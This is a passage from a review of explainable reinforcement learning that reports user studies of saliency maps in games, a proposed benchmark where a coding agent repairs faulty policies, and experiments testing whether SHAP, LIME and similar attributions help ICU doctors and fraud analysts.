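Maps have helped most with questions whose answer was a place on the screen. In Breakout, the students had to notice that one agent was looking at pixels with no role in the game. Olson and colleagues gave a Space Invaders agent a blind spot that hid its own ship. According to Rachum and colleagues, counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. Predicting a move is harder, because a person who knows that a ghost matters still has to work out which way the agent will turn. Inferring a goal from a map is harder still, because a goal concerns what the agent will do many steps later.

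How much a map can help also depends on how well people do without one. At four of the 14 decisions in the strategy game, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement. In the 2021 Pacman experiment, participants also chose which of two agents played better. When they saw random moments, 65% of choices were correct with maps and 54% without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.062). When they saw well-chosen moments, the shares were 71% with maps and 70% without. Maps may therefore partly make up for poorly chosen moments, but choosing better moments is the more reliable improvement.

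Showing several scenes seems to help people understand a strategy, but several explanations of each scene can overwhelm them. In the strategy game, people with both maps and bars ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. In the Pacman videos, the maps changed as the game went on, and some participants found the green areas hard to follow. Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps. None of these experiments varied only the number of scenes, so the best number is unknown.

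People also need to know how to read a map. In pilot tests for the 2021 experiment, some participants mistook an agent that hadn't yet learned what was important for a good one, because its attention was spread widely and it seemed to be considering more information. Participants with AI training chose the better agent more often when they had maps, but there were only four or five such people per condition, so this result only justifies a larger test.

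### Scoring explanations by repairs

Some researchers want to replace ratings with measures that have a right answer. In 2025, Gyevnar and Towers proposed five such measures for debugging: how well a person predicts an agent's next action, goal, sub-goal and behaviour in a hypothetical case, and how long the person takes. Rachum and colleagues argue that a person who understands a broken agent should also be able to fix it.

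The proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a language-model coding agent a faulty policy and one explanation method. The coding agent can use the method repeatedly, run experiments and retrain the policy. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the repaired policy performs. The planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a treasure hunt, and a data centre temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. A comparison run without any explanation method would show whether the explanations help the agent more than reading the code alone.

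Rachum and colleagues have published the design but no results. They expect the comparison run to be hard to beat, because in ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark in which a language model predicted another model's behaviour, no explanation method did better than giving none. EvalXRL would measure how useful an explanation is to a language model, which can process thousands of scores more easily than a person can, so they propose checking its results against repairs by people.

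## Whether attributions help professionals who use or debug a policy

Doctors, fraud analysts and engineers know their tasks far better than most participants in the game experiments knew theirs, and they have more practical uses for an explanation. A doctor must decide whether to give a suggested dose, and an engineer must find out why a controller failed. Several experiments with doctors concern the AI Clinician, a learned policy for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

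### A policy that suggests drug doses

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The training procedure divides hospital records into four-hour blocks and sorts the patients' measurements into 750 groups of similar states. For each group, it selects whichever of 25 possible dose combinations has the highest Q-value. The policy learned only from treatments that doctors had already given, and nobody can look up what the best dose would have been.

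Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how much the AI Clinician's suggestions change doctors' decisions. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs in 16 computer-based trials, the first four for practice. In some trials, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw one of the three additions in the table. The table gives the average difference between the doses doctors chose with each addition and the doses they chose for the same patients with the data alone.

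| Added information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses other doctors had given | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with feature importance | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI suggestions had a statistically significant effect, but adding feature importance made practically no difference. On average, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and senior doctors rated it at 2.0. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained suggestions more closely.

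Nagendran and colleagues ranked more than 40 patient features by how close each was to its average in the patient's group and showed doctors the top five, so their study did not test LIME or SHAP. If a patient's sodium level exactly matches the group's average, it ranks first, even if sodium is about the same in every group and has no influence on the dose. Two patients in the same group get the same suggested dose but can get different lists of "important" features. The lists therefore don't explain the dose, which may be why some doctors commented that the features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

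A change in dose also isn't necessarily an improvement. Nagendran and colleagues counted changes in either direction and had no correct dose to compare them with. If feature importance had changed the doctors' doses more, this would have shown that it was more persuasive, but not whether the new doses were better for patients.

### SHAP charts for a treatment policy

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) used SHAP in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from the same database. The clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient. They saw a text suggestion for the second, a suggestion with a SHAP chart of five features for the third, and a suggestion with a ranking of five possible treatments for the fourth.

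The SHAP values explained the patient's predicted group, not the suggested dose. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 750 groups to predict whether a patient belonged to it, then applied SHAP to that classifier. They chose this combination partly because its explanations looked more clinically sensible than those from other classifiers and methods. Selecting for plausibility may have made the charts look more convincing than a faithful explanation would have.

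Attributing the dose itself would require hiding a feature, reassigning the altered patient to a group, and looking up that group's dose. The difference mattered to one clinician, who asked after seeing the chart why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would be a reason to start fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart could at best show how the low level helped place the patient in a group. The clinician wanted a contrast between the two treatments, couldn't find one, and rejected the suggestion.

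On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone, and said that it increased their confidence more. But they chose the suggested treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they saw no suggestion. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the AI may explain some of the higher ratings. The low agreement isn't evidence of bad decisions, because Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom the AI's suggestion differed from what most doctors had done.

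The clinicians' comments while deciding were more informative than the agreement rate. Seven clinicians made every decision without the AI's help, and two accepted at least part of every suggestion. Three either accepted or rejected each suggestion as a whole. The other 12 negotiated, for example by giving the suggested fluids but holding back the vasopressor to see how the patient responded. Such a decision looks like a rejection in an analysis that counts only full agreement.

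Many objections concerned matters that no attribution could have settled. Eleven clinicians wanted bedside information that the AI Clinician doesn't receive, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised, which helps show whether more fluid would be useful. Feature attributions divide an output among the inputs a policy has, so they can't show how much a missing input would have helped.

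### Whether explanations expose unsafe advice

Explanations could be most valuable when the AI's advice is dangerous, because a doctor might notice that the reasons make no sense. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. Nineteen doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated six cases of sepsis. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves, and two of the six were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

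A screen beside the bed showed each suggestion with four explanations:

- a description of how much better its Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five most important features
- the three training examples with the most influence

Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) versus 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the suggestion itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. As in the 2023 experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour, since the ratings didn't correlate with how much the doctors had looked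 at the explanations.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that 38 doctors in the same simulation would have stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions but only 29% of the safe ones. The eye-tracking data do not suggest that the explanations were the reason for this difference.

However, the explanations had little chance of helping, because Nagendran and colleagues showed the same ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, to avoid also testing the quality of the explanations. A doctor could at most have noticed that an explanation didn't fit the dose. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an accurate attribution of a bad suggestion would help a doctor reject it.

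### Which information changes a treatment plan

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) compared smaller pieces of information. They trained a network to find the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, and used those patients' records to create eight kinds of cue. Twenty-five physicians in specialist training thought aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. Three of the cases came with AI displays that combined different cues.

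Seeing a treatment mentioned could change a physician's plan. For one patient, all the displays mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those 12 gave them. Of the six physicians without a display, one considered diuretics. Physicians also reconsidered a plan when they learned that few other doctors had chosen it, and some chose between two treatments by comparing past patients' outcomes.

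Two cues listed features of the patient. One showed the features most typical of the similar patients, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not see it influence anyone's reasoning. The other showed the most unusual features. For one patient, it listed a history of heart-valve disease, which can make fluids risky, although a recent scan had found no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this cue spent more time checking the patient's heart function and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid.

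The cue with typical features closely resembles the feature importance in the experiment with 86 doctors, which also selected the features that best matched the patient's group. In a model that mostly adds up separate effects, SHAP instead gives a feature with an average value a score near zero, because that value hardly moves the output from its average. A SHAP chart is therefore closer to a list of unusual features, except that it leaves out those that don't affect the output. This makes the failure of the typical features weak evidence against SHAP. The unusual features succeeded, but that is only slightly encouraging because each combination of display and patient produced just five or six decisions.

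### Better decisions without attributions

None of these studies measured whether physicians made better decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) later did so in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They recruited 228 critical-care physicians and gave each of them one of three kinds of advice from a model that finds similar past patients and compares the death rates for each treatment. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis specialists rated every possible treatment for the six complicated cases in the experiment, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the specialists' highest rating for that patient.

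| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No kind of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, although the recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

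No group saw feature attributions, so these results do not show whether attributions help doctors. They also do not show that doctors do best without an explanation. The recommendation came with a sentence saying that it was based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, and the other two groups saw different advice rather than the same advice with an explanation. Testing attributions would require another group that saw the recommended treatment with its attribution scores.

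The experiment does show that measuring agreement with the recommendations can be misleading. The recommendations were often poor, yet the physicians who received them chose optimal treatments most often. When a recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, for example with the same amount of fluid but a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that physicians reconsidered the case when they disagreed with a recommendation. Only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, but five of them were in the group with recommendations.

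Physicians also copied poor recommendations. They chose the exact recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases when they had seen the recommendation and 8.0% when they hadn't, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. An attribution could help if it led more physicians to adjust poor recommendations. It could also do harm by making those recommendations more convincing, and this would be counted as a success if success were measured by agreement with the recommendation.

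### Fraud analysts with LIME and SHAP

Fraud detection is closer to the setting LIME and SHAP were developed for, because a classifier scores one transaction at a time and the merchant usually learns later whether it was fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested both tools with three professional analysts reviewing real online purchases. The model was uncertain about all of these purchases, because the company's system automatically approves or rejects clearer cases. Half were fraudulent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

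| Information shown | Purchases | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and model score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |

TreeInterpreter is an attribution method designed for models made of decision trees. The analysts were more accurate with an explanation from any of the three methods than with the score alone, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. They did best with neither a score nor an explanation. The analysts completed the stages in a fixed order, with the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

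LIME's most common feature appeared in 90% of its explanations, which Jesus and colleagues consider a likely reason the analysts liked LIME least. SHAP and TreeInterpreter explained the same model, but on average they had only 53% of their listed features in common for the same purchase.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts and new purchases under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the actual rate among those that analysts review. Analysts could also pass a difficult case to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work. In place of accuracy, the researchers measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost:

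$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{blocked sales}}(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v \;+\; \sum_{\text{missed frauds}}\alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate sales}}(1+\lambda)\,v}$$

PDR stands for percent dollar regret, and $v$ is the value of a purchase. Blocking a legitimate customer loses the sale with probability $\beta$, and loses the customer's future purchases, worth $\lambda$ times the blocked purchase, with probability $\delta$. The factor $\alpha$ covers the cost of letting a fraud through. Under PDR, missing a fraud worth 2,000 dollars costs a hundred times as much as missing one worth 20, whereas both errors count equally toward accuracy.

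Amarasinghe and colleagues also added groups of purchases with random or irrelevant explanations, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation. With 500 purchases in each condition, they found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter improved the analysts' decisions. Explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' larger experiment either.

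They raise a similar objection to an early medical test of SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthetists use recorded data from operations to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either. But the researchers didn't test them with the predictions alone, so the predictions may account for the entire improvement.

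### What carries over to policies

Experiments on policies can use the same comparisons as the fraud experiments. They should include people who see the policy's suggestion alone, people who also see its attributions, and people who see random scores in the same format. When there is no correct answer, a panel of specialists can rate the decisions. For a controller with a good simulator, researchers could also simulate the results of each operator's decisions and compare the returns.

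The results themselves are harder to carry over because a dose, unlike a decision about one purchase, affects the next suggestion. The AI Clinician's Q-value for a dose assumes that all later doses will also follow the policy. If a clinician gives the suggested fluids now but intends to ignore later suggestions, neither the Q-value nor its attribution was calculated for that plan. Such departures from the policy are likely to be common in practice, since many clinicians accepted only part of a suggestion or postponed it.

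Attributions might also be more useful to engineers than to the people who act on a policy's suggestions, since engineers can examine many cases without time pressure and then change the policy. But in the papers on traffic signals, power grids and robots described earlier, the researchers usually interpreted the plots themselves, which doesn't show whether a grid operator would read them the same way or whether they would help another engineer find a fault sooner. Even specialists can read a convincing explanation into an incorrect chart, as Beechey and colleagues did with the swapped scores of their simulated taxi.

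The account-takeover model that Bento and colleagues explained with TimeSHAP is a better example of attributions helping with debugging, although it is a classifier rather than a policy. The high attribution score for the client's age only suggested where to look, and a separate audit established the fault.
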